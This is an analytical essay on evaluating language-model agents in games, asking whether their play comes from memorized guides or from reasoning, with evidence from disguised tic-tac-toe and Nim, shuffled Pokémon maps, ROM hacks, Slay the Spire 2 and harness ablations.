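Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested surface changes on their own. They disguised two simple games but kept the game tree, meaning all the possible positions and the moves that connect them. Tic-tac-toe had four disguises:

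- *Hidden* has the usual board, but the markers are B and W and the rules don't mention the game's name.
- In *Magic Square*, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins.
- *Magic Square +5* raises every number by 5, so the target is 30.
- In *Story*, players try to cross a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps, and each jump length can be claimed only once.

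The number games are equivalent to tic-tac-toe. In a grid with the rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does, so claiming a number is the same as marking a square.

Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý counted how often a model chose a best move, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also counted how many summaries of the models' reasoning called the game tic-tac-toe. These are the results for the two hardest disguises:

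| Model | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, +5 | Best moves, Story | Named the game, +5 | Named the game, Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 26% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 58% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 41% | 76% |
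| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 44% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 28% | 76% |

For five of the nine models, neither disguise changed the share of best moves by more than five points. The main exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, which both did much worse on Story. No model did worse on the plain Magic Square version than on ordinary tic-tac-toe, perhaps because magic squares are also a well-known puzzle.

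The results were similar for Nim, in which players remove stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. In one disguised version, players dimmed light bulbs, and in another they added stones up to a target. The stone-adding version was the hardest, but even there GPT-OSS 120B only fell from 98.0 to 91.7 percent, and every model named Nim in at least 71 percent of the summaries.

Rada and Lisý conclude that the models' mistakes come more from poor reasoning about the current position than from faulty recall. Their best example is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of the +5 summaries but still played almost perfectly. But a model can recognize a game without naming it, and Rada and Lisý acknowledge that their disguises don't cleanly separate reasoning from recall.

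This makes renaming a weak control. If a model plays as well as before, it may have reasoned from the new rules, or it may have recognized the old game and relied on memory. If it plays worse, the disguised version may simply be harder to work with, even though the game tree is identical. The models wrote far more in the disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. GLM-5.2 went from about 3,800 tokens per move in the ordinary game to 13,900 in Story, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made no mistakes in either, went from about 880 to 2,170.

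Fable 5's run on the Chinese version of FireRed in effect tested whether the model would recognize the game with changed names, and it did. Invented names would probably not have hidden the game for long either, since the plot has a professor who offers three creatures, a rival who chooses next, and an errand in the next town.

### Shuffled maps

A shuffled map is harder to match to the original game than changed names are. Fans of many games use randomizers, programs that rearrange a game's items, creatures or doors so that experienced players can't rely on what they know.

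Suppose a tester changes the road north of Viridian City so that it leads toward Cerulean City instead of Pewter City. An agent that has never read about Kanto has to explore either way, so the change should hardly affect it. An agent that remembers Kanto loses its advantage, and it may do worse than the first agent because it sets off for a gym that is no longer there. The longer it takes to trust the screen over its memory, the worse it does. Gemini's search for the tea suggests that this can take hours.

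The agent's errors are also more specific evidence of memorization than a lower score. Before the run, the tester can list where the original game would send the player at each point, then count how often the agent goes there when nothing in the current game gives it a reason to. An agent that navigates poorly would get lost all over the map, while one misled by its memory of the original would keep heading for the old locations.

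Changing a familiar game tests for memorization only if the model remembers the part that the tester changes. GPT-4.1-mini knew so few routes in Kim and Hwang's quiz that rearranging the rooms of Zork I would probably make little difference to its play. Fable 5 knew the order of the towns in FireRed but had to search for the gaps in ledges, so moving the towns would be a much better test than moving the gaps. Testers should therefore quiz the model on the original map before changing it.

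Qingze Hu announced an experiment of this kind in *The Brave Wanderer*. Fable 5 would play the official FireRed with its familiar graphics but a secretly rearranged map. Hu expects Fable 5's knowledge of the game to turn "from asset to sabotage." That prediction is reasonable, but as of early December 2026, neither Hu nor anyone else appears to have published a result for a language agent on a shuffled version of a familiar commercial game.

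Existing ROM hacks are poor substitutes because they change more than the maps. TASVideos' *Pokémon Blue Kaizo* page describes a version of Blue with redesigned routes, some of them complex mazes, and trainers with much stronger teams, so an agent could fail there even if it had never relied on a guide. According to TASVideos' *Pokémon Emerald Rogue* page, that hack randomizes its map layouts but also turns the game into a series of short runs in which the player chooses a path and starts again after losing.

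A fairer shuffle would change only the connections between towns and caves, not their interiors. The tester would also have to swap only places that the player reaches at similar points in the story, because otherwise the player might meet the strongest trainers right after leaving home. The game must still be possible to finish, so the tool that removes an obstacle can't be placed behind that obstacle.

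### Changed rules

A rule change can conflict with a model's general knowledge of the world as well as with its memory of a particular game. In one game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), for example, the player earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch instead of by working hard.

*SciGame* (2026) has models discover scientific laws, some real and some deliberately altered. GPT-6 Astra was the best model on the altered laws, but even when it could adapt its observations as it went, it succeeded in only 16.7 percent of episodes with one group of them and 1.7 percent with another. The paper suggests that familiar knowledge may keep models from accepting the altered laws.

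That is possible, but a model can also recall the formula for a real law and just check that it fits. With an altered law it has to find the formula itself, which would lower its score even if its old knowledge didn't get in the way. The altered laws may also be harder to infer. Four observations were enough for many of the real laws but not for the altered ones.

One way around this problem is to make the game easier, as HackAtari did. In Pokémon, a tester could remove the old man who blocks the road out of Viridian City. A newcomer could then walk straight on, while an agent following a memorized plan would still run the parcel errand first, a detour that added difficulty couldn't explain.

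### Was the changed game just harder?

For most changes, the tester needs a comparison with players who don't know the original. Suppose people who have never played Pokémon take 60 minutes to reach the first gym in the original game and 90 minutes on a shuffled map, or 1.5 times as long. If an agent needs 1,000 turns for the original and 3,000 for the shuffled map, it takes 3 times as long. Dividing 3 by 1.5 leaves a factor of 2 that the map's general difficulty doesn't explain. Each person should play only one version, because finishing one teaches them a good deal about the other.

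The remaining factor of 2 isn't necessarily due to memory, though. People are much better than current agents at keeping track of where they have been, so a confusing map could slow an agent down more than a person even if neither had read a guide. A comparison with another agent avoids this problem, but the other agent must lack the memory and be otherwise equally capable. A small model that fails the recall quiz isn't suitable, because it probably also sees and plans less well.

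*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses a more suitable design, comparing agents with and without fine-tuning on recorded runs. The agents do Minecraft crafting tasks in which the command "craft" is renamed "make" or a meaningless code such as "z3". A tester could adapt this to maps by starting with two copies of a model that knows nothing about some obscure game and fine-tuning one of them on a walkthrough. Both copies would then play the original game and a version with a shuffled map. If the fine-tuned copy was faster than the other on the original map but slower on the shuffled one, the walkthrough would be the most likely reason.

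## Unfamiliar games compared with well-documented ones

A tester can run the same model and harness on a game that few people have written about, instead of altering a familiar one. An agent that depends on memorized guides should do much worse on the new game. But it may also do worse because the new game is harder, and none of the comparisons so far fully rules this out.

### Pokémon games with and without guides

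Ashok and colleagues built one half of their benchmark, GameBoyWorlds-Playthrough, around Pokémon Brown and Prism, the two ROM hacks from their quiz. The agent starts at the beginning of the game and has ten milestones: getting its first Pokémon, winning each of the eight badges, and defeating the Elite Four, the opponents at the end. For comparison, they ran the same agent on Red and Crystal.

The agent used Gemini 3.6 Flash in a harness with three layers of controllers that broke goals into subgoals, a memory system that stored what the agent found, and handcrafted helpers for reading the screen, navigating and mapping. The harness contained no facts about any of the games and no privileged state, so the agent's knowledge of the plot came from the model or from play.

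On the first frame of Pokémon Red, the agent planned to walk out of town to make Professor Oak appear, which a newcomer couldn't have known would work. It got its first Pokémon and the parcel, then stalled in the laboratory.

In Brown, the agent left the player's house, walked into other houses in the starting town and talked to the people inside. To get a first Pokémon, the player has to walk south to the neighboring town and meet the professor there. The agent never tried to leave town in its first 100 turns, then got stuck in a loop. The results were similar in the other pair of games, where the agent quickly got its first Pokémon in Crystal but never got one in Prism.

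Brown's opening isn't obviously harder than Red's. The agent's plan in Red was to walk out of town, which would have been a good start in Brown too, but it never tried this in Brown, where it didn't know what would happen. Memory of Red's opening, combined with poor exploration, most likely explains the difference, since most people who find nothing in a town will try the exit. Red is somewhat more forgiving, though, because its professor appears as soon as the player starts to leave, while in Brown the player has to reach the next town.

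The gap is also smaller than it sounds. Of the benchmark's ten milestones, the agent reached one in Red and none in Brown, so knowing the plot only got it through the opening. With only four games, even two successes out of two against none out of two could be luck (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.33).

### Fable 5 as a Team Rocket recruit

In *The Brave Wanderer*, Qingze Hu ran a longer comparison with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. The model played a Chinese translation of *Pokémon Edición Team Rocket*, a Spanish ROM hack from January 2026. The player character is a new recruit in Team Rocket, the criminal gang that the hero fights in the official games. The harness and the 2,000-turn limit were the same as in the FireRed run.

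| | FireRed | Team Rocket game | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, halfway along the next road | Middle of the first mission | |
| Time a person would need, by Hu's estimate | 150–180 minutes | 40–60 minutes | 0.2–0.4 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 | 1.5 |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min | 1.3 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 | 1.8 |
| "Blocked" in the model's own text | 264 | 905 | 3.4 |
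| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 | 5.7 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% | 1.4 |
| Times the model updated its notes | 68 | 66 | 1.0 |

Dividing the cost by the human time gives a price for each minute of human-equivalent play:

1. FireRed cost between $73.50 / 180 = $0.41 and $73.50 / 150 = $0.49 per minute.
2. The Team Rocket game cost between $113.44 / 60 = $1.89 and $113.44 / 40 = $2.84 per minute.
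3. The unfamiliar game was therefore between 1.89 / 0.49 = 3.9 and 2.84 / 0.41 = 6.9 times as expensive.

Hu also estimates that the agent finished about 10 percent of FireRed's main story and 1 percent of the hack. That tenfold gap is misleading because the hack takes an estimated 60 to 80 hours, compared with 25 for FireRed.

The human times are guesses, and they probably make the agent look worse than it was. People who play a ROM hack have usually finished the official game, so an estimate based on them would be too short for a newcomer. If a newcomer needed 90 minutes to get as far as the agent did, the price would drop to $1.26 per minute, about three times the price in FireRed.

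The count of blocked moves also overstates the difference between the games. Hu's harness can't detect collisions, so Hu counted how often the model used the word "blocked", but the model wrote 80 percent more in the Team Rocket game. Per thousand output tokens, the count nearly doubled, from 0.51 to 0.98. The records of repeated dialogue include a few cases where the agent went back to a character on purpose.

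According to the log, at turn 456 the agent stood in front of a red-roofed building with a Poké Ball emblem, thought it looked like a Pokémon Center (where players heal their team), and walked on. At turn 1,570 it received a quest and noted that it had to find a chef in the Pokémon Center on that island. It then walked back to the Team Rocket base it had started from. Near the end of the run, at turn 1,968, it was still guessing where the center might be. By then it had begun drawing a map in its notes, using a notation it had made up.

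Hu concludes that the agent's main weakness is turning pictures into a map, since it understood the story, handled quests and even won a rematch after planning and training for it. A memorized guide would make up for this weakness, because an agent that knows which town comes next can get by with a poor map. Without that knowledge, it has to search and may search the same places twice. This fits the table, where the agent kept its notes as diligently as before but wrote more and made less progress.

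Hu describes the agent as having no knowledge of the hack, which overstates the contrast. Nobody tested whether Fable 5 knew the hack, and the player's base is a warehouse from the original FireRed, which the model correctly remembered as having password doors. The hack starts in this warehouse, which the hero of FireRed raids late in the game. Hu acknowledges that its maze is much harder to get through than the quiet town where FireRed begins. Some of the extra cost must come from the maze, but a single run of each game can't show how much.

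### Slay the Spire and its sequel

Newly released commercial games are designed for newcomers as well as fans, which avoids one problem with ROM hacks. In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, fighting turn-based battles with a deck of cards and adding cards along the way. A player who dies starts again at the bottom. The sequel, Slay the Spire 2, came out in March 2026 with the same basic structure but new characters, cards, enemies and events.

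The map, rewards and card order are random, so nobody can memorize a winning route. But a model could have read which cards are strong and how each boss attacks.

Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, tested models on both games for the research group Epoch AI. In their benchmark, SpireClimb, the agent has to click on the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize the results:

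| Game and difficulty | Share of runs won by models | Share won by top human players (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire, base | GPT-6 Astra 98%; other leading models also above 90% | |
| Slay the Spire, hardest | GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, GPT-6 Astra 17%, others almost none | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2, hardest | GPT-6 Astra 35% | 95% |

Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the original at all.

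Astra won twice as often in the game it knew less about. However, the sequel's hardest setting is easier, as the human figures also suggest. Whether Astra lagged behind in the sequel depends on how one adjusts for this:

- Top players won 1.12 times as often in the sequel. If Astra's wins had risen by the same factor, it would have won 19 percent.
- Top players' odds of winning (wins divided by losses) rose from 5.7 to 19, by a factor of about 3.4. The same factor would have taken Astra to 41 percent.
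- Top players lost a third as often in the sequel. If Astra's losses had fallen to a third, it would have won 72 percent.

Depending on the measure, the agent's actual win rate of 35 percent was far better than expected, slightly worse or far worse. Odds are the most sensible of the three measures because they treat wins and losses alike and can't produce a win rate above 100 percent. By that measure, the agent was six points below the expected rate. That gap could easily be chance unless there were several hundred runs, and the human figures are only estimates.

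Mantell and Stewart conclude only that the scores in the original game probably didn't come entirely from prior knowledge. The results support this, but they don't show that prior knowledge was unimportant. To show that, Epoch would need settings at which people new to both games win each one equally often.

According to the newsletter Bayjinger, many of the sequel's most successful players had already spent about a thousand hours on the original, and they say the experience transfers quite directly. Ordinary players do far worse. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the game's developer that people win 16 percent of runs at the sequel's lowest difficulty.

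### An early trial of the sequel

A physicist who had played the original Slay the Spire for more than 200 hours spent $100 to have Claude play the sequel shortly after it came out. The resulting blog post, *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, compares two characters within the sequel, one new and one from the original.

The harness sent the model the full game state as text, including the deck, the enemies' intentions and a description of every effect, so the model didn't have to read the screen. The model could also keep notes from one run to the next.

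The new character, the Necrobinder, has a skeletal companion called Osty. Osty absorbs damage that gets past the player's defenses, and a starting card deals extra damage equal to Osty's health. Strengthening Osty therefore improves both defense and attack. The game's text described how Osty works in plain English on every turn, but neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor Claude Opus 4.6 built a strategy around Osty. The two models played four games in total and never beat the first boss.

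Opus then played the Ironclad, a character from the original, and reached the boss of the second act. This boss, a giant sandworm, was new. It started a countdown from 4 and added cards to the player's deck that could delay the countdown. The description only hinted at what would happen at zero. Opus chose not to play the cards so it could find out, and died in four turns.

This design comes closer than the others to changing only familiarity, because the rules, the harness and most of the enemies stayed the same. But the Ironclad is also a simpler character to play, and Sonnet, the weaker model, played some of the Necrobinder games. The notes also carried over, and they did not always help the agent. Sonnet had written about items it owned in one run, and Opus later incorrectly treated those items as its own.

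Knowledge of the original game also did some harm. The agent kept refusing new cards because it wanted a small deck. The blogger says this makes sense late in a run but is fatal early on, when the starting cards are weak. As in Gemini's search for the tea, the model applied something it had read where it didn't fit. But keeping a small deck is a general strategy, so the same mistake could also have happened in the original game.

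The blogger concluded that models perform very poorly when their training data doesn't help them, but added that newer models might disprove this within a year. Seven months after the sequel came out, Astra won more than a third of its runs at the hardest difficulty, playing from the screen. This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to play new games, but it isn't a conclusive refutation, because the game had changed in the meantime. GosuGamers, a games news site, describes a first major update with a month's worth of reworked rules, balance changes and new content. Astra's training data may also have included material about the sequel.

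### What else changes with the game

Games differ in ways unrelated to guides. Ashok and colleagues set agents short tasks in official Game Boy games. The best success rate on *Deja Vu*, a point-and-click detective game, was 22 percent, while GPT-5 mini completed 84 percent of the tasks in *Bomberman Pocket*. If one of these games had been a ROM hack, a tester might have attributed the whole difference to contamination.

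For ROM hacks, the error is probably in a consistent direction, because fans tend to make hacks for people who have finished the official game and want something harder. Averaging over many hacks wouldn't remove this bias. A tester would have to pick hacks that newcomers find about as easy as the originals, or measure the difference with human players as in the previous section.

Knowledge of a genre causes the opposite error. An agent in Brown already knows how Pokémon battles work, and an agent in the sequel to Slay the Spire knows to watch what each enemy is about to do. In an unfamiliar game from a familiar series, the model can still use part of its prior knowledge. If the agent does equally well in both games, it may have needed no guide, or it may have relied on guides to the first game while playing the second. To tell which, a tester would need a game whose conventions are also unfamiliar,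 such as the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which the next section covers.

The small number of runs is the easiest weakness to fix. Hu played each game once, and the Slay the Spire blogger had about five games for two characters and two models. Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues' simplest agent won three of its ten games on the sequel's lowest difficulty, and they calculate a 95 percent interval of 11 to 60 percent for its true win rate.

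### How long a game stays unfamiliar

A new game is unfamiliar to a model only until people write about the game and developers train the model on what they wrote. People took about two months to document Slay the Spire 2. By May 2026, according to Cheng and colleagues, a public database called Spire Codex listed 576 cards, 293 relics (items with lasting effects), 115 monsters and 66 events. A model trained on that database could start the game knowing what every card does, whereas the models in the March trial had to read what cards did as they played.

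Whether a game is unfamiliar depends on the model. The March trial is still a fair test of Opus 4.6, and someone could rerun it today with the same model, as long as web search is off. It would be a different test for a model whose training data includes the spring and summer of 2026.

This makes progress over time hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues cite a public benchmark on which five model configurations won no games at the sequel's lowest difficulty. Their own agents won three to six games out of ten, and by October Astra was winning 35 percent of its games at the highest difficulty. Better models and harnesses surely explain much of this improvement, but more writing about the game was also available to each later model. A tester could check how much that matters by giving the newest models a recall quiz on the sequel's cards and bosses, including some content from the latest update.

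Game updates make some published advice wrong. An update that changes a card's effect works much like the altered games in the previous section, except that the tester doesn't control what changes. If one model is tested before an update and another after it, they also haven't played quite the same game.

Researchers also make a game less novel when they publish details about it. Ashok and colleagues explain in their paper how to get the first Pokémon in Brown, which their agent failed to discover. Hu published the full log of the Team Rocket run, along with more than 2,000 frames and a video. Publication lets others check the results, but a model trained on these materials will learn where the professor is and may learn where the Pokémon Center is. Logs of failed runs are poor walkthroughs, but a model doesn't need many good pages to learn a few key facts.

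Testers can slow this down in several ways. Epoch AI prefers somewhat obscure games, such as the board game Earthborne Rangers, because people write less about them. VideoGameBench, which the next section covers, keeps some of its games secret. Testers can also publish results but withhold the answers until the next test is ready. To judge a result on any unfamiliar game, readers need to know when the game came out, when the first substantial guide appeared, and when the model's training data ended. The model's release date is a poor substitute for the training data's end date, because the data can end many months earlier.

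### Agreement on direction, disagreement on size

In most of the comparisons, agents did better with well-documented material than with unfamiliar material. They got further in the official Pokémon games than in the ROM hacks, and further with the old Slay the Spire character than with the new one. SpireClimb is the exception, since Astra did only slightly worse in the sequel, if it did worse at all.

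The gap ranges from complete failure on the unfamiliar game to perhaps no difference at all, likely in part because some models are stronger than others. Gemini 3.6 Flash couldn't get out of the first town in Brown, while Fable 5, with much less help from its harness, caught creatures and won battles in a game it presumably didn't know. Ashok and colleagues conclude that even frontier models can't play games like Pokémon without the kind of human-made help that reads the game's memory. Fable 5 won its first badge in FireRed from screenshots alone, which contradicts this as a general claim, though the claim fits the smaller models they tested.

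Astra has also done well on other games that it probably hasn't memorized. It scored 62.7 percent on non-public ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Epoch AI reports that frontier models have averaged above the median human on Earthborne Rangers since Astra's release.

The kind of game probably matters as much. In a Pokémon game, a player without a guide has to walk around to find facts they can't deduce, such as which town the professor lives in. Slay the Spire prints each card's effect on the card, so a player without a guide has to think harder but rarely has to search. Current agents seem to be better at thinking than at searching. If so, memorized guides will help the same model much more in a game with a large map and arbitrary errands than in a card game.

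Fable 5 failed to get past the first road in Pokémon Crystal, but in the nearly undocumented Team Rocket hack it at least moved around the island and trained a team. The availability of guides alone doesn't explain this difference. A tester who had run only these two games might have concluded that guides make no difference.

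## Adding and removing parts of the harness

In an ablation, a tester removes one component of the harness, keeps the model and the game the same, and measures the change in the result. The model was trained on the same guides under every condition, so memorized guides alone can't explain a difference, but they can affect its size. A line of text containing "Viridian City" gives the agent its location, but may also cue the model to recall a guide's instructions for that city.

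### Six games with and without help

*LMGAME-BENCH* tested models with and without two modules, one for perception and one for memory. The perception module reads the board from the game's program and lists it as text, for example "Box at (2,3)". For Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, which have no board, OpenAI's o3 describes the picture instead. The memory module supplies recent states and moves, plus a written reflection on how those moves turned out.

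Ten models played both ways. Each cell gives the score without the harness and then with it:

| Model | Sokoban | Super Mario Bros. | Tetris | 2048 | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 → 0 | 1,540 → 1,268 | 12.3 → 14.7 | 57.8 → 108.2 | 17 → 106 | 1 → 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 1,430 → 1,419 | 13.0 → 16.3 | 114.2 → 113.3 | 126 → 484 | 3 → 7 |
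| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 1.7 | 1,541 → 1,395 | 19.0 → 16.3 | 107.4 → 106.6 | 98 → 335 | 1 → 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 → 4.3 | 1,025 → 1,498 | 12.3 → 23.3 | 120.5 → 117.3 | 177 → 416 | 8 → 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 → 0 | 786 → 1,469 | 11.7 → 10.3 | 44.6 → 106.0 | 32 → 129 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 → 0 | 1,991 → 2,126 | 13.0 → 13.7 | 94.5 → 105.7 | 101 → 182 | 0 → 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 1,028 → 2,047 | 14.7 → 14.0 | 70.4 → 106.7 | 59 → 147 | 0 → 0 |
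| o1 | 0 → 2.3 | 1,434 → 855 | 13.0 → 35.0 | 128.1 → 128.9 | 90 → 159 | 3 → 16 |
| o3 | 2.0 → 8.0 | 1,955 → 3,445 | 31.0 → 42.0 | 128.2 → 128.0 | 106 → 647 | 8 → 16 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 → 5.3 | 1,348 → 1,448 | 15.0 → 25.3 | 97.6 → 120.6 | 111 → 487 | 2 → 4 |
| Random play | 0 | 987 | 10.2 | 100.4 | 117 | 0 |
| Average gain | 1.97 | 289 | 5.6 | 17.8 | 217.5 | 3.2 |
| p-value | 0.014 | 0.18 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.043 |

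The p-values come from paired t-tests, which compare each model with itself. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the test works like this:

1. Subtract each model's score without the harness from its score with it. Four models gained nothing, and the other six gained between 1.7 and 6 points.
2. Average the ten gains, which gives 1.97.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, about 2.05, and divide it by the square root of 10. This gives a standard error of about 0.65.
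4. Divide the average gain by the standard error. The result, t = 3.02, would be this far from zero only 1.4 percent of the time if the harness made no difference on average.

Five of the six games pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But running six tests makes a false positive more likely, and only Candy Crush still passes under the simplest correction, which divides the threshold by six. Most scores are averages of three runs, but those for o1, o3 and all of Ace Attorney come from a single run. The researchers call this analysis preliminary.

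The memory module also makes it harder to tell how much of the play comes from the model being tested, because o3 wrote the reflections for every model. In the published examples from 2048, o3 identified which tiles had merged and linked this to a plan for the next moves. A weaker model with this module therefore received some of o3's reasoning along with a record of its own play.

### Gains that depend on the model

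The model and the harness don't make separate contributions to the score, because the number of points the harness adds depends on the model. Statisticians call this an interaction. In Sokoban, o3 gained 6 points and GPT-4o gained none. In 2048, where the player slides and merges numbered tiles, GPT-4o gained 36.3 points and o3 lost 0.2. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two models' gains, which is 6 points in o3's favor in Sokoban and 36.5 in GPT-4o's favor in 2048.

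One explanation is that an aid helps most when it makes up for the weakness that limits the model. Suppose a model solves a puzzle only if it reads the board correctly and finds a plan. If it reads half of all boards correctly and can plan a solution for 80 percent of those, it solves 40 percent. Perfect perception would raise this to 80 percent. A model that reads equally well but can plan a solution for only 10 percent of the boards it reads correctly would go from 5 to 10 percent. This probably describes Sokoban, where the text version of the board helped only models that could plan. In 2048, by contrast, o3 already did well from the picture. Without help, GPT-4o did worse than random play, and with help it did only slightly better than random, so its large gain doesn't mean it became a good player.

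Aids can also overlap. The researchers tested each module separately in these two games:

| Game and model | Neither | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 2048, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
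| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In 2048, adding memory alone raised o4-mini's score by 17.5 points, and adding perception alone raised it by 19.4. If these effects simply added up, the score with both modules would have been 134.5, but it was 120.6. A developer who started with both modules and removed only memory would see a drop of 3.6 points and might conclude that memory hardly mattered. In Sokoban, the two modules together raised Claude's score by more than the sum of their separate effects, but with three runs per condition this could easily be chance.

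Because of these interactions, the ranking of models can change with the harness. In Tetris, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 19.0 to 12.3 without the harness and lost by 16.3 to 23.3 with it. The ranking changed more in Candy Crush, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and o3 rose from fourth to first. However, without the harness, eight of the ten models scored below the average for random play, so most of that ranking was noise.

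### The PokéAgent speedrun

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues designed the PokéAgent Challenge partly because the public Pokémon runs had mixed up the effects of the model and the harness. Agents play Pokémon Emerald from the start until they beat the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones as fast as they can. The game keeps running while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning adds to its time. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes and the best speedrunner 18 minutes.

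The researchers ran five models in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, though it needed more actions than Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also passed every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini runs. GPT-5.2 was between the Gemini models and Claude in both time and cost.

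To compare harnesses, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues put the same kinds of models into Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are general-purpose programs for coding agents. Like agents in the PokéAgent harness, these agents received the screen, a map, the team and the contents of the bag. They also had tools for pressing buttons and finding paths. Even so, they lost track of what they were doing over thousands of decisions and often misjudged how far they had got in the story. The researchers conclude that long games require better long-term memory and detailed plans that the agent keeps revising.

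That seems likely, since the agents had similar information about the game. But the PokéAgent harness adds more than memory and plans. It also has separate agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking whether an objective is complete. Another agent diagnoses why the player is stuck by comparing its situation with map data from the game. Someone would have to remove these parts one at a time to find out which ones matter.

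The frontier models that made almost no progress without a harness wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in dialogue loops. The researchers call a harness a prerequisite for any progress, which was true of the models they tested in 2025. However, how much harness an agent needs depends on the model. Fable 5 later earned a badge in FireRed with little more than notes and summaries.

The competition entries show that a good harness can make up for an older model. Deepest's agent finished in 2 hours 4 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, faster than the newer Gemini 3 Flash averaged in the organizers' harness. Deepest had also written its agent a guidebook, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its tools. The winner, Heatz, took 40 minutes and used a language model mainly for preparation. The model wrote scripts for each part of the route, and Heatz then trained small neural networks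 to imitate the scripts and improve on them.

### Three models in one harness on Pokémon Red

An anonymous hobbyist's *Research Notes* from 2025 describe what happened as the writer added aids one by one to a harness for Pokémon Red. The writer ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 but kept no scores, so these are impressions and not measurements:

| Aid | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Tool that walks to a chosen square | Claude rarely used it, partly because it couldn't tell which square was which |
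| Colors marking where the character can walk | Necessary for halfway competent navigation, though models still tried to walk through marked obstacles |
| Text giving the current location | Without it, models made up a location and acted on it |
| Labels that the model attaches to places | A small benefit, but a wrong label could distract it for hundreds of actions |
| Marks on squares already visited | Slight, until the prompt told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search" |
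| A second model that gives advice when the first is stuck | Helped more than it hurt, but sometimes repeated the first model's mistakes |
| Text maps drawn by the model | Probably harmful, because the maps were often nonsense |

The same aid suited some models better than others, and more memory could help one model but keep another stuck on a mistake. The writer found that o3 was best at keeping track of its conversation history, which made a false note more damaging. After misjudging the position of the first Pokémon by two squares, o3 searched the wrong spot for hundreds of actions. Claude's vision was worse, but it discarded earlier mistakes more quickly.

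Knowing the game also did not keep the models from acting on mistakes in their context. All three knew that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of town, yet they often mistook an assistant in the laboratory for Oak and spent hundreds of actions trying to progress on that assumption. This is another instance of the knowing-doing gap. An aid that corrected the false belief might have let the model use knowledge it already had. The resulting progress would have come from the harness and pretraining together, and splitting it into percentages would not describe it well.

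The harnesses were not quite identical, because the writer adapted the formatting to each model. Claude received the game's data as several pieces of text attached to a tool's result. Gemini seemed to use the screenshot reliably only when all the text came first in one block, and o3 often missed tool results, so the writer moved o3's information into a separate message. Using the same format for all of them would have measured how well each model handled a format designed for Claude. The writer was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude under these conditions, despite Gemini's lead on the public streams.

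### What "vision-only" harnesses pass to the model

Descriptions of harnesses are unreliable, so comparing harnesses requires reading their code. Hu reviewed nine open-source Pokémon harnesses, and some described as showing only the screen also read coordinates and a map number from the game's memory every turn. In one, the model never received the screenshot and worked entirely from text recognition and data from the game's memory. Anthropic's starter harness for teaching supplied the model with the player's money count, badges, coordinates and team, as well as the text of dialogue.

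The one screenshot-only harness stopped after 100 turns and had no way to store memories, so comparing it with one of the others would change both perception and memory. Hu chose well-known projects rather than a random sample, so the audit can't show how common privileged state is in general. But it does show that a label like "vision-only" is not enough to define an experimental condition.

In Hu's later Pokémon Sapphire run, the agent won its first badge nearly 700 turns earlier than in FireRed. Hu mainly credits two changes to the harness, but the game had changed too, so we can't tell from these runs how much the harness changes helped. Running the old harness on Sapphire would have provided the missing comparison.

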